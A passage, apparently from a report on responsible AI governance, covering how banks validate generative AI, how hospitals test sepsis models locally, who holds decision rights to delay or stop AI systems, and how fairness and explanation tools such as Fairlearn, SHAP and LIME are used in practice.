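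Like the insurer's RAI lead, validators cannot inspect most of what they are supposed to assess. A foundation model, the large general-purpose model underneath such a tool, learns from far more text than anyone could check. Banks have bought models from vendors before, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code or data. It still expects the bank to understand the product's design and compare its results with actual outcomes. Comparing results can partly make up for a limited understanding of the design when the product is a credit score, but both tasks are difficult with a language model.

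The vendor may also change the model between reviews. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that SR 11-7-style validation assumes a model stays stable during that time. In their hypothetical example, a hedge fund uses an outside company's language model to trade on news. An upgrade to the model could shift the fund's returns without triggering an alert, because the data feed, the language model and the trading step would each still be working. An annual validation would have missed the insurer's late-reporting problem in the previous section in much the same way.

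Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, wrote while SR 11-7 was still in force. They keep its structure and add tests for generative AI.

| Difficulty | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| The same input can produce different outputs | Record every setting, including those of the random number generator; if outputs still vary, measure how much their meaning varies |
| A summary can be fluent but incomplete | Score completeness, factual accuracy and fluency separately |
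| Small changes in wording may alter the answer | Add misspellings, swap in synonyms or reorder the source documents, then compare the outputs |
| A good average can hide a weak area | Group the inputs by topic or style and look for groups with many errors |
| The model may invent facts | Compare its statements with the source, or have it answer several times and look for contradictions |
| The model may use offensive language | Run a large set of outputs through a model trained to detect it |
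| A simpler tool might do the job | Compare the model with, for example, a tool that copies out key sentences instead of writing new ones |

They also propose testing for bias and explaining individual outputs, though they concede that nobody yet has a good way to explain a generative model's behaviour as a whole.

Testing a call summary for invented facts is very different from checking a default rate. In one test, the validator has the model write several summaries of the same call and treats disagreement between them as a warning sign. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass. In another, a second model judges whether the transcript contradicts the summary, and that model makes mistakes too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore want people to check a sample of the automated results.

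In a hypothetical case, an automated check flags 40 of 1,000 summaries as containing invented facts. The validator reads 100 of the 960 that passed and finds invented facts in five. If that rate holds for the rest, the check missed about 48 bad summaries. Without the sample, the validator would have reported an error rate of at most 4%, when the real rate could be nearly 9%.

Because testing cannot establish whether the model works, the proposal relies heavily on controls around it. The bank can restrict the tool to one approved task, train people before they get access, keep records of how they use it, and have an expert review each output before it affects a decision. It can also add guardrails, which are filters that block harmful requests or outputs. Validators then have to check that the controls work as well as the model. This includes checking whether the expert reviewers read the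 outputs, which is closer to auditing than to statistics.

The bank would also have to repeat the tests after every vendor update, so it needs notice of changes, as the insurer does. The agencies may eventually say more about what banks should demand of suppliers. In September 2026 they proposed new guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

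It is unclear how many banks run tests like these. Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a proposal and their own views, not an account of Wells Fargo's practice. Researchers have mostly interviewed bank staff other than validators, and even *Trade-offs in Financial AI* included no validators among its interviewees at the five banks.

Figures from asset managers give a rough idea of AI governance in the wider financial industry. Aldridge and Krawciw found that 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings also reported a formal AI governance policy. Some of the other 51 may have one that they did not mention. The paper also includes a LinkedIn poll, open to anyone interested, in which 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for agentic AI. Because the respondents were self-selected, the poll is weak evidence of how common such frameworks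 are.

### Committees and local tests in hospitals

A hospital that buys a predictive model faces a question familiar to a bank's validators, whether a model that worked on the vendor's data also works on the hospital's own patients. The best-known example is the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

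Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. They found 63%, while Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. Guessing would achieve 50%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

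Whether eight is too many is a clinical question. It may be acceptable on a ward where a nurse can check a patient in two minutes, but on a busy ward, nurses may start to ignore the alerts, including the correct ones. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients. A data scientist who knows only the model's accuracy can't settle this alone, so clinicians have to help choose the threshold and decide who responds.

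Some hospitals bring these people together in an AI committee. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes the one at Duke University's health system, which was managing 52 models at the time. A model there undergoes a silent evaluation, in which it makes predictions about current patients but the predictions are hidden from clinicians. The committee then looks at whether the model helps in practice before allowing general use.

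Once doctors act on an alert, they may prevent the illness that the model predicted, which makes a correct prediction look like a false alarm. Banks have a milder form of this problem. The silent stage solves it because doctors don't see the predictions, so the hospital can compare them with what happens under ordinary care. The hospital also gets results quickly, since patients develop sepsis within days, whereas a bank may wait years for a loan to default.

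Unlike Duke, many hospitals are not research institutions with their own data scientists. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports, based on a 2023 national survey, that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

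The hospitals least able to build a model are also the least likely to check one. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79% got them from the company that provides their electronic health records. An independent hospital with thin margins may have nobody who could repeat the Michigan test, even though it has the records to do so.

The following year's survey was more encouraging. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), the federal health IT office reported that about four in five hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and about three in four for bias. These figures are self-reported, however, and an "evaluation" could be a study like the one at Michigan or a few hours' work in a spreadsheet. The surveys also concern predictive models. A tool that drafts a doctor's notes has no later event to check against, so the hospital has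 the same difficulty evaluating it as the bank has with its call summaries.

### Inherited and invented rules

Companies without a supervisor or a tradition of clinical testing have to design such procedures themselves. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about how their organisations come to trust generative AI in software. Of the topics they studied, governance varied most by sector. Regulated industries get their governance from outside, while providers of business software and services with no external regulator have to create their own.

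In the defence company the researchers studied, export rules determine where the AI may physically run. For the architect of a driver-assistance system, car safety standards determine what evidence the company must collect. A company that modernises other firms' software, by contrast, has set up an internal centre to work out its methods. The researchers placed a retail bank at the fourth of their five levels of governance, where a company builds its policies into its tools and processes. Most of the software service companies were at the second or third level.

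The details complicate this contrast. The bank's strictest rule, that a person must approve what any AI system produces, is its own corporate policy, according to the engineering lead Bosch and colleagues interviewed. They also count a payments company and an insurance software specialist among the service companies, though both serve heavily regulated industries. A national government's digital service had no AI policy when about 94% of its development staff were using generative AI every day. Its team set its own rule never to give the model citizens' raw personal data.

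The sample also has no hospital and only one bank, and the companies that had to invent their governance were mostly technology firms. The retail and hospitality group from the first section, whose units read its charter differently, is better evidence of what happens in an ordinary company without such a regulator. A bank's units could also read a charter differently, but its validators and auditors would be looking for those differences.

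Inherited rules don't always come with a method that works for AI. The driver-assistance architect has a target of no more than one failure in 100 million hours, but told the interviewers that "we don't have the tools or methodologies" to show that an AI system meets it. Bank validators reviewing language models lack both a working method and a target.

Inherited controls can also cost more than they bring in. Bosch and colleagues note that the bank has strong governance and expensive safeguards but lets AI do little more than make suggestions, a trade-off its engineering lead accepts in return for lower risk. The lead also reported that colleagues were pasting AI-written material into their work without recording where it came from, and that people who hand their thinking to AI lose the ability to judge what it produces. Losing that ability is the more serious problem for this bank, because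 its main safeguard is a person who approves the output.

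## Who can delay, change or stop an AI system

A bank employee who has to approve everything an AI system produces can reject a bad summary, but usually can't switch the system off. Switching it off requires a decision right, which is the formal power to approve, delay, change or stop a system. At the invented insurer, the RAI lead and the claims manager agreed on conditions for the claims assistant, and the chief operating officer signed. Because all three agreed, they never found out what would happen if the RAI lead objected and the other two wanted to go ahead.

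The outcome would depend on which of four powers the RAI lead had.

| Power | What the RAI lead could do | What a determined claims manager could do |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Read the test results and give an opinion | Thank the RAI lead and go ahead |
| To impose conditions | Keep water damage claims away from the assistant | Ask the chief operating officer to drop the condition because it costs too much |
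| To delay | Hold up the launch until the vendor explains the errors | Ask the chief operating officer to set a deadline |
| To veto | Refuse the purchase, or withdraw the assistant later | Appeal, or find a tool that escapes review |

In practice, the powers to delay, change and stop a system overlap. A delay with no end date works like a veto, and so does a condition of approval that eliminates the savings expected from the system. If the chief operating officer can quickly overrule a veto, the person who holds it has little more than a right to be consulted.

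The RAI lead's veto is also easier to use early. Before the insurer signs the contract, it loses very little by refusing the assistant. A year later, the claims department may have let 20 handlers go and be unable to cope without the assistant. The RAI lead could still veto it, but customers would then wait months for their money.

Nobody appears to have counted how many companies grant each power, or to whom. The best figures are for consultation. In a survey by Kallina and colleagues, 59% of teams building AI for regulated industries involved legal or compliance staff, about twice the share among other teams. On the power to set conditions, Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading firms wrote responsible AI criteria into purchasing and product development, so a tool had to meet a risk threshold before release. They don't say how many firms do this, and their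 evidence comes mainly from technology companies.

In ordinary companies, the clearest examples of the two stronger powers come from the older control functions. A bank normally waits for its validators before using a model, except in urgent cases. Duke's hospital committee has something close to a veto over launches, because it must agree before a model goes into general use. An RAI lead in a retail group has no such tradition to rely on.

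### What practitioners asked for early on

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Few of the interviewees had any formal power. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. When asked about having the autonomy to make important decisions, a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said, "More senior people are making the decisions." Several others said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A junior colleague with the same concerns might have been ignored.

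Much of what held responsible AI practitioners back was how their companies measured work. Companies mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue, and product teams tracked clicks, new users and how many customers left. Preventing a harm doesn't show up in these measures, which makes a two-week delay hard to justify. Performance reviews often ignored responsible AI work, and often nobody knew whose job it was. Product teams also worked to short deadlines.

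The interviewees also described arrangements that helped:

- a route for taking a problem to management
- internal review boards
- procedures that held teams to what they had promised
- RAI staff who sat inside product groups or worked closely with lawyers

Most of them hoped that companies would one day require an RAI review before releasing any new feature.

The call for a veto came from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held later at a machine learning conference. Thirteen groups of four to six people discussed a fictional company that makes AI products. Several groups said that a company should first ask whether an AI system is appropriate, and must stop work if the answer is no. They wanted many people to have the power to stop work, from individual employees protected as whistleblowers to oversight committees, investors and board members. They also wanted nobody to be able to overrule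 a decision to stop.

This is weaker evidence of what practitioners want than it may seem. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on RAI, and they included academics, officials and campaigners as well as people from industry. They were also designing rules for an imaginary company and did not have to meet its deadlines. The interviews are closer to real working life, but Rakova and colleagues classify the employers only by whether they sell to businesses, consumers or both, so readers cannot separate the ordinary companies from the technology firms.

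Later research suggests that the basic problem has lasted. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 papers, and more than 120 of them mention that RAI work ranked below other AI development. Many of these papers are based on interviews with people who care about RAI and may notice neglect more than their colleagues would. Still, the complaint is consistent from 2019 to 2025.

The papers also show that a formal right to be consulted gives RAI staff less influence when their work has low priority. They often have to work within the schedule and budget of the team whose product they are checking. If that team allows three days for a fairness evaluation, the evaluator has time to run a standard test but not to investigate an odd result. The company has then met its own requirement to consult RAI staff, even though they had little chance to find problems. Practitioners also report pushback from leaders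 when RAI work would cost money or delay a launch. Some senior RAI practitioners also put product work first, often assigning new staff to model development instead of RAI.

### Who answers for AI in 2026

Surveys from 2026 include many more companies, but they mostly cover who is accountable for AI rather than who can stop it. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 chief information security officers ("security chiefs" here) by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives.

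| Company's annual revenue | Security chiefs who answered | Most common owner of AI governance | Security chief is the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | Security chief (26%) | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer (38%) | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 7% |

Between 15% and 19% of the security chiefs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives the lower figure as 14%. Some of these companies may have put a committee in charge instead.

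The ranking for the largest companies is shaky because only about three people in a group of 73 separated first place from the chief information officer, who came second with 18%. Both sponsors could also benefit if companies decide they need new security leaders or more advice.

In smaller companies, responsibility for AI risk most often falls to the security chief, whose expertise is in keeping attackers out. A security chief can cut off a chatbot that leaks data, but may have no say over an assistant that treats some customers unfairly. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that companies could blame security chiefs for AI incidents they had no power to prevent, and cites experts who want security chiefs to have authority that matches their accountability.

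Executives in the same company may also disagree about who decides. The consultancy Pearl Meyer, which advises boards on executive pay and leadership, asked whether it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 53% of board members said yes, compared with 34% of top executives. In an earlier Pearl Meyer survey, covered by Fortune (2026), 45% of board members ranked clear ownership and decision rights among the three most important factors in being ready for AI, compared with 22% of top executives. Board members may believe they have settled who decides when the people who would have to act on that are unsure.

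The Conference Board, a research organisation whose members are companies, surveyed 775 leaders. According to *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026), 37% of them said that ownership of "AI-related leadership decisions" was inconsistent or unclear. Those decisions could include training or staffing, so the 37% doesn't measure the share of companies where nobody knows who can stop an AI system.

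Where AI was highly integrated into the organisation, 85% reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% where it was still being explored. Perhaps companies sort out ownership once they depend on AI, or only those with clear ownership get that far. Either way, early projects probably run under the vaguest rules. Many leaders also seem to want responsibility spread more widely. 30% favoured distributing it across levels and functions, while only 5% thought a traditional model centred on one leader suited AI best. Spreading responsibility may work well for everyday decisions, but in an emergency someone has to know that they are the one who must decide.

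### Why control of the budget is not a safety veto

Between April and June 2026, IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives from 20 industries who were responsible for AI. IBM calls them chief AI officers, though some have other titles. Only 18% said they had full control over decisions about AI investment, and 61% said AI decision rights were clearly defined and consistently applied. IBM sells AI systems and consulting, so these executives are potential customers who would probably welcome a finding that they need more authority.

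The 18% figure measures control of investment, which is the power to decide which projects get money. It is not the share who can stop a dangerous system, because people usually make investment decisions by comparing costs with returns, and an unsafe system can have excellent returns. For example, if the insurer's assistant wrongly recommends declining 50 claims a month, worth £1,500 each on average, and the handlers follow its advice, the insurer pays out £75,000 a month less than it should. An executive who looks only at financial results would have a reason to expand the project.

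Some AI needs no investment decision. The email supplier's summary button came free with software the insurer already had, so nobody could have refused to fund it. Conversely, a bank's validator can delay a model without controlling its budget.

IBM's other figures on stopping projects are also about performance. Of the chief AI officers whose organisations reported the strongest results, 96% said they stop or cut investment in projects that fail to deliver, even if a senior executive sponsors them. Of the rest, 46% said the same. Only 31% of all respondents said clear thresholds for stopping AI projects were critical to success. A company could have a strict performance threshold and still have no rule for stopping a profitable system that harms customers.

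Giving the chief AI officer a safety veto as well would not necessarily help. If the company judges this executive by how many AI projects succeed, each veto would count against them. A chief risk officer or head of compliance has less to lose by blocking a project.

### What gives a review board force

A company can also give decision rights to an algorithm review board, a committee that examines proposed AI systems and may be able to reject them. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly set up steering committees or oversight boards with members from several departments. Committees of the board of directors are different. They typically meet a few times a year and are better placed to set policy than to judge a single system such as a claims assistant. Hinton reports that 21% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more had fully set up a directors' committee on AI ethics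 or responsible AI, compared with 9% of smaller companies. Between 43% and 48% had no plans for one.

A review board may have little power, because its power depends a great deal on money. Hadley and colleagues (2024), whom Deng and colleagues cite, describe companies that adopt ethical practices selectively, when these fit their business incentives. If a board has to ask the claims department to pay for each test, the department can be just as selective about which tests it funds. If the insurer's claims manager had refused to spare the senior handlers who re-examined old claims, a board would have had only the vendor's accuracy figure to rely on.

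A board also needs an executive sponsor who ranks as high as the sponsors of the projects it reviews. If the chief operating officer has promised investors faster claims handling, a board that reports to a mid-level compliance manager will struggle to delay or stop the claims assistant.

The most practical way to give the board power over AI systems is to make the board's approval a required step in the release process. If a company builds its own software, engineers can set up the release system to block any model the board hasn't approved. A company that buys its AI can have the finance department withhold payment until the board approves. Without such a barrier, people fill in the forms late or not at all.

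Even a well-placed barrier can stop only the changes that have to pass through it. The update that made the insurer's assistant treat late reporting as grounds for refusal came from the model developer, two companies away. It involved no new release or payment at the insurer, so a board that can only approve launches would have had no say in it. The board also needs the right to reopen a decision and someone with the access to turn the system off.

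### Getting results without formal power

Practitioners who can't order a change have to persuade people. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners at ten organisations between April and June 2022. They included engineers, designers, policy advisers and auditors in fields such as health, energy, finance and social media. The sample is more varied than most, though three interviewees worked for organisations devoted entirely to responsible AI or AI governance. The interviewees met obstacles both when senior leaders started responsible AI efforts and when employees lower down did.

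They also disagreed with colleagues about which values to put first. At the insurer, for instance, the privacy officer might want to delete data on customers' ethnicity that the RAI lead needs to compare error rates between groups. Both would be doing their jobs properly, and neither could settle the disagreement by citing the company's principles, because those include both privacy and fairness.

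Varanasi and Goyal identified ten "value levers" that practitioners use in such situations. The term comes from earlier research on technology design and means a quick, open-ended activity that gets a team talking about values while it works on a product. In an invented example, the RAI lead asks each member of the project team to read aloud a letter declining a flood claim, as if it had arrived at their own home. The exercise takes ten minutes and needs no permission. It may persuade the claims manager to limit the assistant, but the manager doesn't have to change anything.

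One person Rakova and colleagues interviewed took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to key colleagues. Others brought up the investigative news organisation ProPublica in meetings, with questions like "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" Some argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release, and the company set up a full-time responsible AI team only after seeing their results. Some of these volunteers risked their careers.

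Appeals to regulation and to customer demand also work. In studies that Deng and colleagues cite, work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it. This gives an ordinary company some influence over its vendors, though it may not realize it. When the insurer's RAI lead emails the vendor to ask for error rates by customer group, the vendor's own RAI staff can show the email to their managers as proof of demand, so even if the vendor answers poorly this year, it may give a better answer next year.

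Deng and colleagues also report a concern that relying too much on business arguments reduces RAI to a branding exercise. These arguments are weakest where the harm is profitable and unlikely to become public, such as when a company wrongly declines claims from customers who don't complain.

### Colleagues who think RAI does not apply to them

People who see no problem are harder to persuade. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed one technology organisation for about 22 hours in 2023. They sat in on meetings of its AI governance team and of several project teams, watched a member of the governance team work with a data scientist, and interviewed people on both sides. They originally meant to improve the organisation's templates and checklists.

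The governance team had already provided instructions, training and personal coaching, but the data scientists mostly ignored them. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part on data sources, which she needed for her own task. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. One team filled them in after the work was done, to show clients that it complied. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked directly about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

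Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. People who have mostly read about AI discriminating by race or gender may conclude that a project involving neither is safe, and overlook its effects on privacy or physical safety. The researchers therefore built a tool that uses a language model to write short stories about surprising and severe harms that a practitioner's own system could cause. In one story, a system that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

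Nahar and colleagues tested the tool with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. Those who saw the tool's stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. These effects are large, but the participants were in a study and had no deadline to meet. The researchers looked for early signs of reflection, such as questioning an assumption, because a lasting change of attitude could take years to observe. The method might also direct attention to the wrong risks, because it deliberately selects the most severe stories, and a dull, common error may do more harm in total than a dramatic, rare one.

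The observations come from a single technology organisation, so they can't show how claims managers or nurses would react. They do suggest that goodwill and good templates are not enough when colleagues are free to ignore them. The obvious remedy is to make the review compulsory and give somebody the power to refuse approval.

### Arguments about a veto

The most common complaint about such a power is that it creates a bottleneck. In IBM's survey, 75% of respondents said that governance, risk or compliance delays "AI-driven action". The figure doesn't measure how long the delays last, whether they prevented any harm, or whether anyone involved had a veto. Executives responsible for getting results from AI may also be quick to see a necessary check as a delay.

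A veto causes a bottleneck mainly when too many cases go to the person who holds it. Suppose the insurer's departments make 60 requests a year and a full review takes the RAI lead two weeks. Reviewing every request in full would take 120 weeks. If only ten requests carry enough risk for a full review and the other 50 need a two-day check, the work takes 40 weeks, which one person can manage. The insurer could also set a deadline for each review and send overdue requests to the chief operating officer.

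A second, serious objection is that people will avoid anyone who can say no. Many workers already use unapproved AI tools, and one of the Swiss interviewees could imagine circumventing checks. With a veto in place, the claims manager would have more reason to describe the assistant as "document summarisation". Sorting cases by risk adds another reason, because a harmless-sounding description also gets a quicker review. The insurer can reduce the temptation by checking a few low-risk approvals each quarter to see how staff really use the tools. Extending the veto past launch also helps, because a misleading form then delays it by only a few months.

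The third objection is that if the RAI lead can stop a system, the claims manager may leave the search for faults to the lead and assume that anything approved is safe, even though the claims manager knows far more about claims. The RAI lead may also become too cautious, because colleagues will remember a harmful system the lead let through more than a useful one the lead stopped.

Banks address the first part of this by requiring developers to test a model even though validators will also check it. The insurer could likewise require the claims manager to provide the evidence that the assistant is safe and to answer for it after launch. Persuasion alone may not be enough to make product teams take responsibility. In the technology organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, the governance team relied on coaching and templates, and the data scientists still treated RAI as somebody else's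 concern.

These replies work better for a limited veto than for the one proposed at the machine learning conference, which nobody could overrule. An RAI lead can misjudge a system, and wrongly blocking a tool that detects sepsis earlier could lead to deaths. A company could let one named executive overrule the veto, but only in writing, with reasons and a copy to the board. The executive could not later claim to have been unaware of the objection.

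The case for a temporary power to pause is stronger, because a mistaken pause usually wastes only a few days' work. In the IBM survey, chief AI officers with the strongest results were nearly four times as likely as the others to say they could quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. They were also far more likely to let AI output trigger actions automatically (96% compared with 40%). Both figures are self-reported, and well-run companies may just do both. Still, neither figure is evidence that being able to stop a system holds a company back, and a company that can stop quickly can take more risks.

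Several people can each have the power to delay, change or stop an AI system, including those who run it. At the insurer, the claims manager switched off the recommendations in the fourth month without waiting for the RAI lead or the chief operating officer. In a hospital, the senior nurse on duty might have this power over alerts, provided that the ward can still care for its patients without them.

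## Fairness, explanation and documentation tools in daily use

A nurse or claims manager who can pause an AI system still needs evidence that something is wrong with it. Some of that evidence comes from complaints and monthly figures, and much of the rest comes from tools that data scientists and reviewers use before launch and, ideally, afterwards. Research on responsible AI practice has concentrated on fairness testing, explanation and documentation, each of which has its own tools.

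| Tool | What goes in | What it computes or records | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness toolkit (Fairlearn, AIF360) | A model's decisions, the true outcomes where known, and each person's group | Approval and error rates for each group, and the gaps between them | Data scientists, who report to validators, lawyers or an RAI lead |
| Explanation method (SHAP, LIME) | A trained model and the cases to explain | How much each piece of information raised or lowered a prediction | Developers and validators, sometimes the employee handling the case |
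| Checklist, model card or datasheet (a model card's equivalent for data) | The team's answers | Purpose, data, people affected, test results and reasons for decisions | Reviewers, auditors and whoever takes over the system |

### One loan model and two measures of fairness

Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are free code libraries that compute fairness metrics. They also offer ways to change a model that scores badly, by adjusting the training data, adding a constraint during training, or altering the model's decisions afterwards. A data scientist can get a dozen metrics from a few lines of code, but still has to decide which ones matter.

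One common metric is the selection-rate ratio, which compares the share of each group that the bank approves:

selection-rate ratio = P(approved | group B) ÷ P(approved | group A)

Here P(approved | group B) is the probability that the bank approves an applicant from group B. Under the four-fifths rule, from US hiring guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

Equal opportunity is a different standard, which looks only at people who would repay:

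P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

In an invented example, a bank's model produces these results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 250 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 400 | 200 |
| Approvals among those who would default | 100 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
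| Approval rate among those who would repay | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 200 ÷ 250 = 80% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity because good applicants have the same 80% chance of being selected in both groups. But the selection-rate ratio is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The metrics give different results because half of group A would repay and only a quarter of group B would. Better predictions would not fix this. A model that never made a mistake would approve 500 people in group A and 250 in group B, and the ratio would fall to 0.5.

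Someone at the bank therefore has to decide whether to change the model. To reach a ratio of 0.8 by lending more, the bank would have to approve another 100 people in group B. Only 50 of the people it now rejects in that group would repay, so at least 50 of the new borrowers would default, which could damage their credit records for years. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) warns that some common fairness measures can have harmful consequences, especially for marginalised groups. The bank could instead approve 125 fewer people in group A. Even if those 125 included all 100 future defaulters, the other 25 would have repaid. It could also set a different cut-off for each group, but that may itself count as discrimination.

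The practitioner should also question the estimates of who would repay. A real bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it estimates this from past loans. If it used to charge group B higher interest, more of those borrowers will have defaulted, and the model will have learned from their defaults. The model could then satisfy equal opportunity according to these estimates while still disadvantaging group B because of the higher rates its members were charged in the past.

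A sensible next step is to look for information, such as a postcode, that lowers group B's scores without improving the predictions. According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), practitioners often skip this kind of investigation and just enforce a somewhat arbitrary metric on an existing system. Fairlearn can compute the consequences of each option, but a lawyer has to advise on which legal standard applies, since the four-fifths rule was written for hiring, and a senior lender has to decide how much extra default risk the bank will accept.

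### What SHAP and LIME compute

Fairness metrics describe results across many people, whereas explanation methods can account for a single prediction. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, using a formula from game theory for splitting joint earnings.

Suppose the bank's model predicts a default risk of 10% on average but 22% for an applicant who has missed payments and just started a new job. It would predict 16% from the missed payments alone and 14% from the new job alone. The missed payments add 6 points if SHAP counts them first (from 10 to 16) and 8 if it counts them second (from 14 to 22). SHAP takes the average, 7. In the same way, the new job adds 4 or 6 points, an average of 5. The two contributions add up to 12 points, the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average. With more pieces of information,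 SHAP averages over all possible orders, or approximates that average when there are too many.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to these predictions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula approximates how the model behaves for similar people and may be wrong for others.

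A developer can use either method to find faults. If an applicant's reference number strongly affects the prediction, for example, something is probably wrong with the data. A lending officer might use the results to tell a customer why the bank refused the loan. But the numbers describe only the model. The 7 points for missed payments don't show that the model is right to weight them so heavily, or that paying on time would reduce the customer's real risk by 7 points.

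Some researchers would avoid such methods for serious decisions. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) cites Rudin's argument that an explanation added afterwards may not represent the model faithfully. The alternative is a model people can read directly, such as a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information.

### Early studies of misuse

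Kaur and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use SHAP or a GAM to find faults. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into a study that used US census data and a model predicting who earned more than $50,000. For one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

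Eleven people at a large technology company explored the data and model with one of the two tools. They noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age 38. One who saw the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important information appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they considered it just as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment. Everyone in both studies had an explanation tool, so the results cannot show whether people would have noticed more without one.

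Fairness toolkits led to a different mistake, which was trying to prevent bias by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) asked 11 practitioners to think aloud as they worked with a toolkit, and surveyed 56. Nine of the 11 identified sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine made this mistake. Some of the 11 worked in finance, retail, or oil and gas, so the study partly covers ordinary companies.

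A model that never sees a person's sex can still discriminate by sex, because it can often infer sex from other information, such as occupation or past purchases. Deleting the attribute from the data also makes it impossible to check for bias. Without the group column, the bank could not calculate the ratio of 0.6 or compare the two 80% figures. A lender that has good legal reasons to keep sex out of the model can store the information separately for testing, if the law allows. However, finance practitioners told researchers that they also face limits on collecting demographic data.

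Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners tasks that an ordinary company might have, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, or predicting for an insurer how much medical care people would use. The participants came from research and industry, in fields including healthcare and finance. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten did the hospital task without a toolkit, then had a tutorial and used a toolkit for the insurance task.

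The toolkits helped these ten newcomers start discussing unfair predictions and how to reduce them. But 12 of the 30 participants ran every available metric without considering what each one meant, and accepted the model once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. These 12 included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine participants with moderate experience and two of the 11 with the most. With the loan model, someone working this way would get one passing result and one failing result, and could report whichever was more convenient.

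All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the task. This suggests that people learn more from conversation than from code, although those who seek out such conversations may be more careful to begin with. The interviews may also have influenced the results. One newcomer said that the discussion with the interviewer, more than the toolkit, had changed their view.

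### Wider use since 2023, and some of the same errors

Until about 2022, many practitioners in such studies had never used a fairness toolkit or even heard of one. Deng and colleagues found this has changed since 2023. Practitioners now use toolkits to audit products and adapt SHAP and LIME to highlight the information that matters to a particular reader. They value these tools because the tools save them from writing everything from scratch. Most of this evidence comes from technology firms.

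More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that even people responsible for RAI work often lack the expertise and training to do it well. In interviews published in 2025, some practitioners still wanted to use fairness toolkits but did not understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares selection rates, and equal opportunity. At the bank, these practitioners would not know why the model passed one test and failed the other.

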